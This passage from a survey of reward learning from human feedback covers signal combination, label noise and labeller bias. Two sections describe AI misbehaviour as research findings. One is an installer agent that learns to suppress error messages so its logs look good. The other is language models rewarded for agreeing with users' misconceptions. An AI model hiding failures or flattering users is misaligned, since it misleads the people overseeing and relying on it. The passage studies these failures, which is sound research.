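Only the labelled methods used the failed attempts, and they did no better than plain cloning. A larger experiment, with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 attempts, gave 46% with outcome labels and 48% without any practice data.

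The corrections came from an automatic coach. This scripted expert took over when the king tilted or slid, a grasp missed, or a simulation predicted that the king would topple, and then handed control back. About 1,000 coached attempts raised success from 30% to 35% in the main test, a gain unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of trials. But in an easier test with the king centred, the coached policy scored 46% and plain cloning 50%. Kripner and Straka also trained a small network by reinforcement learning to adjust the arm's joints by up to three degrees, but four runs brought no improvement.

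The small gain from successful attempts isn't surprising, because at 32% success, 1,000 attempts yield only about 320 new examples. In the same simulator, going from 1,000 to 3,200 demonstrations raised success from 32% to 40%, so 320 more demonstrations would add roughly 2 points. With intervals of about ±3 points, the tests could easily miss a gain that small. They would have detected a halving of the failure rate, which would have raised success from 30% to 65%.

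Several differences from RECAP could explain why nothing like that happened. The chess model had no advantage labels in its original training, so it had to learn what they meant from a few thousand episodes. It did learn something, since asking for bad behaviour slightly lowered its success rate.

The labels were also less selective than RECAP's. Kripner and Straka set their threshold at the 30th percentile of advantages, so about 70% of all frames were above it. Among the practice frames, 72% from successful attempts and 48% from failed ones counted as positive, whereas RECAP usually labels about 40% of practice data positive. Amin and colleagues may have contributed to this difference by describing their threshold for the original training in two conflicting ways, as the 30th percentile and as leaving 30% of the data positive. A loose threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the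 outcome labels didn't use a threshold and worked no better.

The value function could be another weak point. Kripner and Straka's first version memorised its training episodes and was no better than chance on new ones. Four seconds into an attempt, a smaller replacement ranked a successful episode above a failed one 85% of the time. But the label depends on identifying which movement was at fault, which is harder than predicting whether an attempt will fail.

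The coach was the same script that had supplied the demonstrations. A person might have corrected the arm in ways the script never tried. This seems a weaker explanation, because a script that succeeds in 93% of its own episodes should provide decent corrections, and human operators are often inconsistent.

The most important difference may be the kind of improvement each task needed. RECAP's clearest gain from practice alone was in speed, on a task where the robot already succeeded most of the time. Kripner and Straka measured only success, and their arm's main problem was precision, since a grasp a few millimetres off can topple the king. Training with labels can favour the better grasps among those already recorded, but it doesn't search for new ones. HIL-SERL looks for better grasps by continuously updating its value estimates and policy as the arm practises, which may suit a precise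 task better. Kripner and Straka's joint-adjustment experiment was the closest they came to such a search, but it used a different algorithm and no human corrections.

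## Combining several human signals in one estimate of the reward

The robot systems described so far use each signal for a separate purpose. The alternative is to estimate one reward from all the signals jointly, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general formula for doing so.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues model whatever a person does to teach a robot as a choice c from a set of options C. If r is the reward the person has in mind, the probability of that choice is

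P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a movement but not the press of a button. When the options are two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The exponential form follows from assuming that a person settles for options that are good enough. If we know only how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, the exponential form is the distribution over choices that matches this shortfall with the fewest further assumptions. If two options differ in reward by 1, the average shortfall is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3.

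| Signal | What the person could have chosen | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any course of action they could have shown | That course of action |
| Comparison | Either of two clips | The behaviour in that clip |
| Correction, by pushing a moving arm | Any push they could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
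| Switching off | Pressing the button, or leaving the robot alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing the planned path |

Switching a robot off is the least obvious case of a human signal about the reward. Suppose a robot arm's owner wants either speed or care, and the arm is about to press hard on a RAM card. If the owner wants care, pressing is worth −2 and stopping is worth 0, so at β = 1 the probability that they switch the arm off is 88%. If they want speed, pressing is worth +1 and the probability that they switch it off is 27%. Switching off therefore multiplies the odds that the owner wants care by 3.3.

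But this model counts leaving the arm alone as a choice, which shifts the odds towards speed by a factor of about 6, even if the owner had just looked away. The model also breaks safe interruptibility, because if the owner stops the arm for a reason unrelated to the task, the robot still lowers its estimate of the reward for whatever it was about to do.

The designer partly decides the choice set for a given signal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, but it defines a correction as any change to the whole course of action. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, every possible correction still ends at the goal, so a correction reveals nothing about how much the person values getting there. Under the wider definition, a correction could reveal this, because the person might have sent the robot somewhere else.

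### The same evidence, different conclusions

If the choices are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each signal has its own choice set and its own β. For each candidate reward, the learner multiplies together the likelihoods of all the signals and the reward's prior probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

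Suppose speed and care start out equally likely. The owner demonstrates a slow insertion, which is three times as likely if they want care, so the probability of care rises to 75%. They then compare two clips and pick the faster one. The fast clip is worth 1 more than the slow one under the speed reward and 1 less under the care reward. At β = 1, the owner would pick it with probability 0.73 if they want speed and 0.27 if they want care. The odds of care fall to 3 × 0.27 / 0.73 = 1.1, or a probability of 53%.

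If the engineer doubles β for the comparison, those probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the probability of care falls to 29%. The robot will now pursue a different reward, even though the owner's behavior is the same and only the assumed reliability of the comparison has changed.

Adding a signal can also make the estimate worse. If the owner wants speed, the comparison alone (at β = 1) gives speed a probability of 73%, but adding the demonstration lowers it to 47%. Adding comparisons had a similar effect in the Atari game Private Eye, although that system combined the signals in stages.

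When comparisons are the only signal, rescaling the reward makes up for a wrong β. With two signals, rescaling can make up for an error that multiplies both values of β by the same factor, but not for an error in their ratio.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested a joint estimate called DemPref. It models the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features, such as how close a robot's hand gets to its goal and how far it stays from an obstacle. DemPref first estimates the weights roughly from demonstrations, then refines them using comparisons.

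With simulated people, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon landing and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. In the reaching task, though, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, but still better than starting with none. Palan and colleagues blame the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm. The formula probably adds to the problem by treating each demonstration as independent evidence. Three identical demonstrations count as much as one with three times the β, so a flaw that appears in all three looks like a strong preference.

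Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extend this work in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and in effect to 1 for comparisons. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the odds of the person choosing it over the other therefore rise by 2% in a demonstration and by a factor of 2.7 in a comparison. Both papers also drop the sum over alternatives from the formula for demonstrations, so the formula leaves out what else the person could have done.

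In a test with a real robot arm, 15 people trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the DemPref robot. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that it didn't try to reach the goal. But people did not find DemPref any easier to use, and some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The study did not test comparisons alone, so the evidence that combining demonstrations with comparisons works better than comparisons alone comes only from simulation.

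Bıyık and colleagues also improved the questions. An earlier method looked for pairs of clips where the robot couldn't predict the answer, but two identical clips meet that standard perfectly. They instead maximise the information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidate rewards. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. If speed and care are equally likely, the example comparison above scores 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 2. In tests, people found the new questions easier to answer and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

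The order in which the learner processes the signals doesn't affect a joint estimate, but the order of collecting them matters if earlier signals determine later questions. Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration is equally informative at any time, while a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions. This argument is convincing for a single question but less certain for a series, because the robot picks the best next question each time without planning ahead, an approach that Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge has no performance guarantee.

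### Estimating how reliable each signal is

Whether to start with demonstrations also depends on how reliable the person is. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons later, but their simulated people never made mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if β is the same for both signals.

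When people choose unreliably, a comparison can reveal more about the reward than a demonstration, even though a demonstration is a choice among far more options, because many of those options may reveal almost nothing. If eight out of ten possible routes are equally good under every candidate reward, a person choosing nearly at random will demonstrate one of those eight about 80% of the time. A comparison can include only the two informative routes. When people choose reliably, demonstrations reveal more, because a comparison can only test one aspect of the reward at a time, and the person may not care about that aspect.

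To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues ask a person to give feedback as if they wanted a known reward, then find the β that makes that feedback most probable. They tested this on small grids where the reward depended on the colour of each tile. When simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β led to much better results than a default of 1, and nearly matched the true β. It also helped with some systematic biases, but not with excessive optimism.

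Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the owner in the example wants care but picked the fast clip by mistake. At an assumed β of 5, that mistake cuts the probability of care from 75% to 2%. At 0.2, the probability only drops to 71%, and later answers can easily correct the error. But if people never make mistakes, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.

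Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming a low level of human rationality when there is no good estimate of it. This seems sensible for a single signal but riskier for several. When a comparison is combined with a demonstration, for example, discounting the comparison gives more influence to the demonstration, which may be the one that is wrong.

A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one test, the simulated people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A robot that assumed 1 for all three overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons, and most of the harm came from its choice of which feedback to ask for. In another test, the assumed β was too high for every signal, and demonstrations were the most reliable. There, the error did more harm when the robot interpreted the feedback than when it chose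 what to ask for.

Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for five rewards each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Fitting β to each signal improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which signal to ask for. The study is small, and its calibration method requires people to pretend they want a reward someone else chose. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in some settings.

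### When the assumed options are wrong

Even with the right β, the learner can misread a choice if it is wrong about which alternatives the person had. Suppose the owner inserted the plug slowly only because the joystick couldn't move faster. They would have done the same under either reward, so the demonstration is no evidence for care. The probability of care should then stay at 50% after the demonstration and drop to 27% after the comparison. A learner that assumes the owner could have moved faster would instead end at 53%.

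*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by simulating people who always demonstrated the best route available to them across grids with patches of lava. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the wrong assumption helped. The best option is the best one in either the person's set or the robot's assumed set.

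| Options the robot assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and others | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows are equal and opposite because swapping the real and assumed sets turns any gain into an equal loss, provided the person would make the same choice from either set. The last figure comes from a few extreme cases. Each row covers only 24 trials, the median loss was zero in all five rows, and the worst single loss was 24.7.

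In those extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Suppose the only routes open to the person cross 8 or 9 squares of lava, and they choose 8. The robot assumes that they could have crossed 0, 2, 5 or 8. Since 8 is the most lava on that list, it concludes that they like lava. If the list had included 9, the choice would be weaker evidence, because someone who likes lava would probably have picked 9. At β = 1, adding 9 to the list lowers the probability that such a person chooses 8 from 95% to 27%.

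Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes these reversals less likely. But the peanut and joystick errors both come from assuming too many options, so a large set mainly replaces rare severe errors with more moderate ones. They also drew most of the choice sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one more realistic test, people considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered one that avoided the lava altogether. This small difference caused a loss of 0.67.

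Combining signals also requires an assumption about which signals the person could have given. Multiplying the probabilities works if the robot asks for one type of feedback at a time, but if people can choose how to respond, their choice of signal is also informative. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every possible correction led through lava, switching it off was strong evidence that lava was bad, and a robot that took the unused corrections into account learned more. Accounting for the choice helped most when people chose their signal carefully, but led to large errors when they chose at random and the robot assumed they had a reason.

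## Random errors in human labels

The rationality parameter β models mistakes that are more common when the two options are close in value. People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are, such as pressing the wrong key. The simplest model of these mistakes flips every answer with the same probability e.

### What random flips do

Suppose a person prefers clip 1 with probability p. The label favours clip 1 if they prefer it and don't slip, or if they prefer clip 2 and do:

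p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a person prefers one clip with probability p = 0.9, and a fraction e = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, that clip is labeled as preferred 74% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a preference probability q into a reward gap of log[q / (1 − q)], so the fitted gap falls by roughly half, from 2.20 to 1.05. With enough labels, the reward model still ranks the two clips correctly for any e below 50%.

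Flips do make the order harder to detect. The share of labels for clip 1 was 0.40 above an even split and is now only 0.24 above it, a reduction by the factor 1 − 2e. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², or 2.8 times here. (The rule is accurate for close pairs. For nearly unanimous ones the increase is larger, because flips also add scatter.)

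| Flip rate e | A 90% preference appears as | Fitted gap (true gap 2.20) | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.82 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |

Flips also distort the scale of the reward. At e = 0.2, no preference can appear stronger than 80%, so no reward gap fitted directly to the labels can exceed 1.39. Small gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size, while a gap of 6.9 shrinks to 20%.

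### Why a few wrong labels can do more harm

The rule assumes that the learner averages many labels for each distinction it has to make. A neural network with far more weights than labels can instead memorise the wrong ones, and the resulting errors in the learned reward can accumulate over time. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the action values can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100δ, although this worst case requires the errors to add up instead of cancelling.

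*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tested the effect of random mistakes by adding them at various rates to the labels of the program that knows the game's score. The paper's human annotators got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong. At those rates, the added mistakes had a minor effect in most games, as the table above would suggest, but they badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

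A likely reason is that rewards in that game are rare. Suppose only 340 of 6,800 pairs (5%) contain a real difference. If 10% of labels are wrong, 306 of those pairs are labelled correctly. If a mistake can also turn a tie into a preference, the 6,460 ties produce 646 false preferences, about two for every correct one. Rarity was also why cleaning a few labels helped so much in Road Runner. Mistakes only partly explain the poor result with human annotators in Montezuma's Revenge, because the annotators also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not.

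Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared different kinds of imperfect teacher on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One simulated teacher always picks the clip with more true reward, and each of the others has a single flaw:

- One flips 10% of its answers.
- One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1.
- One skips pairs in which neither clip earns much.
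- One declares a tie when the two clips are close.
- One gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a step ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the last one.

The two learning algorithms tested did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with those that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the two that gave random wrong answers. One of those two, the Bradley-Terry teacher, behaves exactly as the learner assumes, so the poor results with it are hard to attribute to a wrong model of the teacher. A shortage of labels seems a more likely cause. On the four-legged walking task, the algorithms did better with skips and ties than with perfect answers, perhaps because a strict choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their predicted rewards too far apart.

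### How often annotators agree

Nobody has a true reward to check the labels of language-model answers against, so researchers measure agreement instead. If two people answer independently, flip at the same rate, and there is one right answer, they agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e². This rearranges to

(1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

so the increase in labels needed is 1/(2a − 1).

In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on almost 80% of a sample of 300 prompts, which corresponds to a flip rate of 11% and a need for 1.7 times as many labels as if there were no errors. Other papers report much lower agreement, partly because they measure it differently. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four possible labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two random annotators would therefore agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25%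 by chance. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that five annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of items. Even with a flip rate of 11%, five people would be unanimous on only 55% of two-way choices.

People may label the same item differently because they want different things, not because anyone made an error. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many labels per item and found that, for some pairs of answers to open-ended questions, annotators chose every option about equally often. More careful labeling would not resolve these disagreements.

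Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. This corresponds to a flip rate of 20%, the same as in the worked example. People repeated their first preference in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when it had been slight, and in 34 of 46 (74%) otherwise. The sample is small, so the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But the result fits the finding that individual operators were also inconsistent in when they took over.

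High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, because annotators who share a bias will agree on the wrong answer.

### Making training tolerate wrong labels

One remedy is to build the errors into the formula. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random by replacing the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, and Ibarz and colleagues did the same. Half of the random answers happen to be right, so this is the flip formula with e = 0.05.

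The change limits the influence of any single label. Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a 99.9% chance of winning, but the annotator mistakenly picks clip 2. The ordinary loss is −log 0.001 = 6.9, and its gradient with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 0.999, where the maximum is 1. The adjusted formula in effect treats the label as a mistake, reducing the loss to 3.0 and the gradient's magnitude to 0.018. If the assumed error rate is correct, the formula also undoes the shrinkage of the fitted gap.

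It is unclear how much this helps, because Ibarz and colleagues report no runs without it. Lee and colleagues describe a test of the same idea that brought only marginal gains, but they applied the numbers to the label instead of the prediction, training towards 0.9y + 0.05. This is label smoothing, which works differently. In the example above, the wrong label would still pull with a force of 0.949. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the adjusted likelihood.

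Robust losses likewise limit the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. The absolute error |y − P| can't exceed 1, and the logarithmic loss can't exceed 2.08 when truncated to the first four terms of its series expansion.

Filtering goes further and removes suspect labels. Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, computes −log P for each label, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. It derives a threshold from the largest loss ρ among the labels it trusted in the previous update:

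threshold = −log ρ + ρ/2 + tolerance

If ρ is 0.2, the model gave every trusted choice a probability of at least 82%, so it gave the opposite choice at most 18%. That 18% corresponds to a threshold of 1.71 without the tolerance. The tolerance is larger early in training, when the model is less reliable. RIME trains on labels below the threshold and sets aside most of those above it. It reverses a label if the model gives it a probability below 0.1%.

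A filter that starts with a random reward model would throw out good labels as readily as bad ones. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict how unfamiliar each state is, while the agent explores without any human labels.

Cheng and colleagues compared these remedies with 30% of labels flipped. The walking tasks have scores, and the robot-arm tasks have success rates.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
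|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated logarithmic loss | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Filtering did best, although results varied widely between runs. The method in the fifth row could drop up to 30% of the labels, which happened to match the true flip rate. A real user wouldn't know that rate. RIME's advantage comes partly from its preliminary training. In two-legged walking, filtering without the preliminary training scored 457, and the preliminary training without filtering scored 483. Filtering also risks removing useful labels, because a label that conflicts with the reward model's prediction may be a mistake or may be one that would have corrected the model.

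Collecting more labels is a simpler remedy. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, doubling the labels at a 30% flip rate should give slightly worse results than the original number at 20%. RIME's scores fit this prediction well. Two-legged walking scored 741 with doubled labels at 30%, against 806 with the original number at 20%. Four-legged walking scored 301 against 400, and the button task 80% against 92%.

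Those extra labels were on new pairs, but engineers can also ask several people about the same pair and take the majority answer. With a flip rate of 20%, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. But each pair then needs three labels, so the rule gives 4.8 labels for every clean one, compared with 2.8 for single labels on different pairs. If flips are random and the reward model generalises well, it is more efficient to label new pairs. Repeated labels are more useful for finding pairs that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, for example, an automatic judge's agreement with people depended heavily on how much the people agreed with each other.

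### Whether artificial flips resemble human error

Most of these tests flip every label with the same probability. The repeated comparisons suggest that human errors concentrate on close or confusing pairs, which changes how much harm they do. Suppose someone guesses at random on the closest 40% of pairs and judges the rest correctly. They err 20% of the time, as in the worked example, but every clear preference is still labeled correctly. The random guesses teach the reward model that close clips are about equal, which is nearly true. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model failed to separate many similar clips but learned that crashes were bad, and the agent played well.

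In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. With labels flipped uniformly at random at that rate, the learner would need about 140 times as many labels, and it failed completely, with a return of −2,237. With the model's own labels it reached −201, because most of the model's errors involved similar images. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal, neither kind of label was good enough.

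Errors on confusing pairs can do more harm than errors spread uniformly. Li and colleagues also tested RIME with labels flipped on particular pairs, such as those to which the reward model gave nearly equal rewards. At an overall error rate of 10%, targeted flips gave lower scores than uniform ones in 83% of comparisons across three simulated walking and running tasks, though many differences were small relative to the variation between runs. At 30%, flipping the labels on the pairs that the reward model was least sure about cut the score in the running task from 473 to 182. RIME has trouble with these labels because a wrong answer on an uncertain pair doesn't look improbable.

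This test probably overstates the problem. It reverses the labels on all the most uncertain pairs, whereas a confused person would get about half of them right. The pairs that confuse a reward model may also differ from those that confuse a person.

Li and colleagues also report that RIME was not the best of four algorithms in 94% of their settings on the running task, and in 63% and 56% on the two walking tasks. The 94% is weaker evidence against RIME than it seems, because RIME had only tied with the ordinary method on the running task in Cheng and colleagues' own tests. Still, an advantage under uniform flips doesn't guarantee one under other errors. For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward score with a probability distribution, which can represent doubt about an ambiguous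 pair. The design addresses noise and biases such as answer length together, so any improvement can't be credited to its handling of random error alone.

The few tests with real people also fit poorly with the assumption that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward that experts had written. If those errors had been uniform flips, 100 labels would have been about as informative as four correct ones, yet RIME learned repeated backflips from 100 labels. Either many of the errors must have been on pairs where the choice hardly mattered, or the students were judging something sensible that the experts' reward left out.

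Clips that look similar can differ in important ways. For example, a half-inserted RAM card looks much like a fully inserted one, and an annotator who guesses on such pairs fails to give the robot the distinction it most needs.

Some human labels are worse than chance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. Independent random errors can't push the error rate above 50% when the underlying judgements are better than chance. These annotators were probably responding to something other than the reward, and more labels from them would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

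## Systematic bias in human feedback

Suppose engineers compare two policies for inserting the USB plug. Policy A succeeds in 80% of attempts, and anyone can see when it fails. Policy B succeeds in 60%, but three quarters of its failures leave the plug looking fully inserted. Careful labellers therefore count 80% of A's attempts and 90% of B's (60% + 30%) as successes, so they prefer B.

Collecting more labels makes the wrong answer more certain, because the labellers all make the same mistake about the same clips and their errors don't cancel out as random ones would. If a labeller watches one attempt by each policy and calls a tie when both look the same, B wins 18% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.2) and A wins 8% (0.8 × 0.1). B therefore wins 69% of the comparisons that have a winner, while a labeller who knew the true results would give 73% of them to A. After 11 comparisons with a winner,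 B is ahead 91% of the time, and after 101 it is almost certainly ahead.

Labellers could catch some of B's hidden failures by tugging on the plug. If they caught more than a third, B's apparent success rate would drop below 80% and they would prefer A. A few dozen attempts checked this way could be more useful than thousands of clips.

### Coaching instead of judging

Some biases come from what annotators are trying to do. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the human annotators were also trying to teach the agent how to play, which helps explain the poor results from their feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

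In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators' penalty for deaths made the agent passive. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of fetching a key worth 1 and otherwise dies. By the game's score, trying is worth 0.4 on average. If the labels subtract 1 for a death, trying is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the best policy is to stand still, which the annotators presumably didn't want.

In Pong and Breakout, the people giving feedback cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward, the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball go past, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

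Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, probably because the reward model scores each moment separately. If it gives a high score for being near a ladder, the agent can keep collecting that score without climbing it.

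Coaching isn't always harmful. In Beamrider, human labels worked better than the program's, probably because people rewarded useful intermediate steps.

These annotators had already been told to judge only the outcome they could see, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the bias. Every run included that instruction, so its effect is unknown. Ibarz and colleagues recommend demonstrations as a more consistent way to guide exploration, but the human-labelled runs included demonstrations too. COACH changes how the learner interprets ratings, which doesn't directly help with comparisons.

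The size of the problem is uncertain because the analysis of the human-trained reward models used only one run per game. People also labelled clips about once every 12 rounds of practice, while the program labelled them after every round, so late labels may account for some of the gap.

### Judging from an incomplete view

A labeller who does try to judge the outcome may not be able to see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. They assume that the user compares logs by the return they expect from each one:

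b(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The log is o, s is a possible course of events, B(s | o) is the probability the user assigns to s after reading the log, and G(s) is the true return of s. Ordinary reward learning uses b in place of G, so it trains the agent to make its work look good to the user.

Suppose the agent can install a graphics toolkit, and the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 3, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. If the agent suppresses the message, a failure is worth −3, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. If the toolkit doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have hidden a failure or not tried. A trusting user thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, so they value such a log at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6.

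| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0 | 1.2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

The agent learns to suppress errors. Normal logging would look best only if the user thought the probability of a hidden failure was above two thirds. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of a similar task, the agent switched to normal logging at exactly the point their theory predicted.

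A user who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally prints no message, but the agent can print a long log that the user would rather not read. If the user assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print the log every time.

Lang and colleagues describe two behaviours, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the truly best policy because it makes people overestimate its work more. In overjustification, the agent reduces people's underestimation of its work but lowers the true return. They prove that reward learning produces at least one of the two if what the person sees depends only on the state and the policies that look best are different from those that are best. The result also covers direct preference optimization. As evidence from outside toy examples, they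 cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human approval can raise evaluators' error rate.

One remedy is to include the user's beliefs in the learning formula. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases where ordinary reward learning failed. The modified method found the best policy in three of them, but they attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback there didn't fully determine the return. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't show how much the user minds the suppression.

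The simulated user's beliefs were also known exactly, as a person's never would be. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but this is guaranteed only when the feedback would be enough to determine the return if those beliefs were correct. Showing labellers more of what happened seems more dependable than relying on assumptions about their beliefs. Where that is expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on a full view with many cheaper ones based on a partial view.

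### Preferring agreement

People may reward a language model for agreeing with them when they are wrong, even with all the text in front of them. A model's tendency to agree in this way is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested and looked for a cause in human comparisons of responses.

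They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then predicted the human choice with

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

where φᵢ is 1 if feature i favours answer A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if neither, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. A weight of 0.24, for example, raises an even chance to 56%. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 points. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more popular.

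Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions to test what happens when agreement and truth conflict. The model of human preferences used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

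The test was deliberately severe, since each false answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowd-workers couldn't look anything up. But they had no stake in the misconception, and a user who believed it might well have judged less accurately.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgements or helping labellers evaluate answers. They didn't measure the effect of such help, but one experiment indicates how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, and the Claude 2 preference model picked the best of the model's 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always preferred the truth did the picking. Prompting the preference model to value truthfulness reduced sycophancy, but much less than the ideal judge did.

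Human preferences are only one cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and selecting answers with its ordinary preference model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

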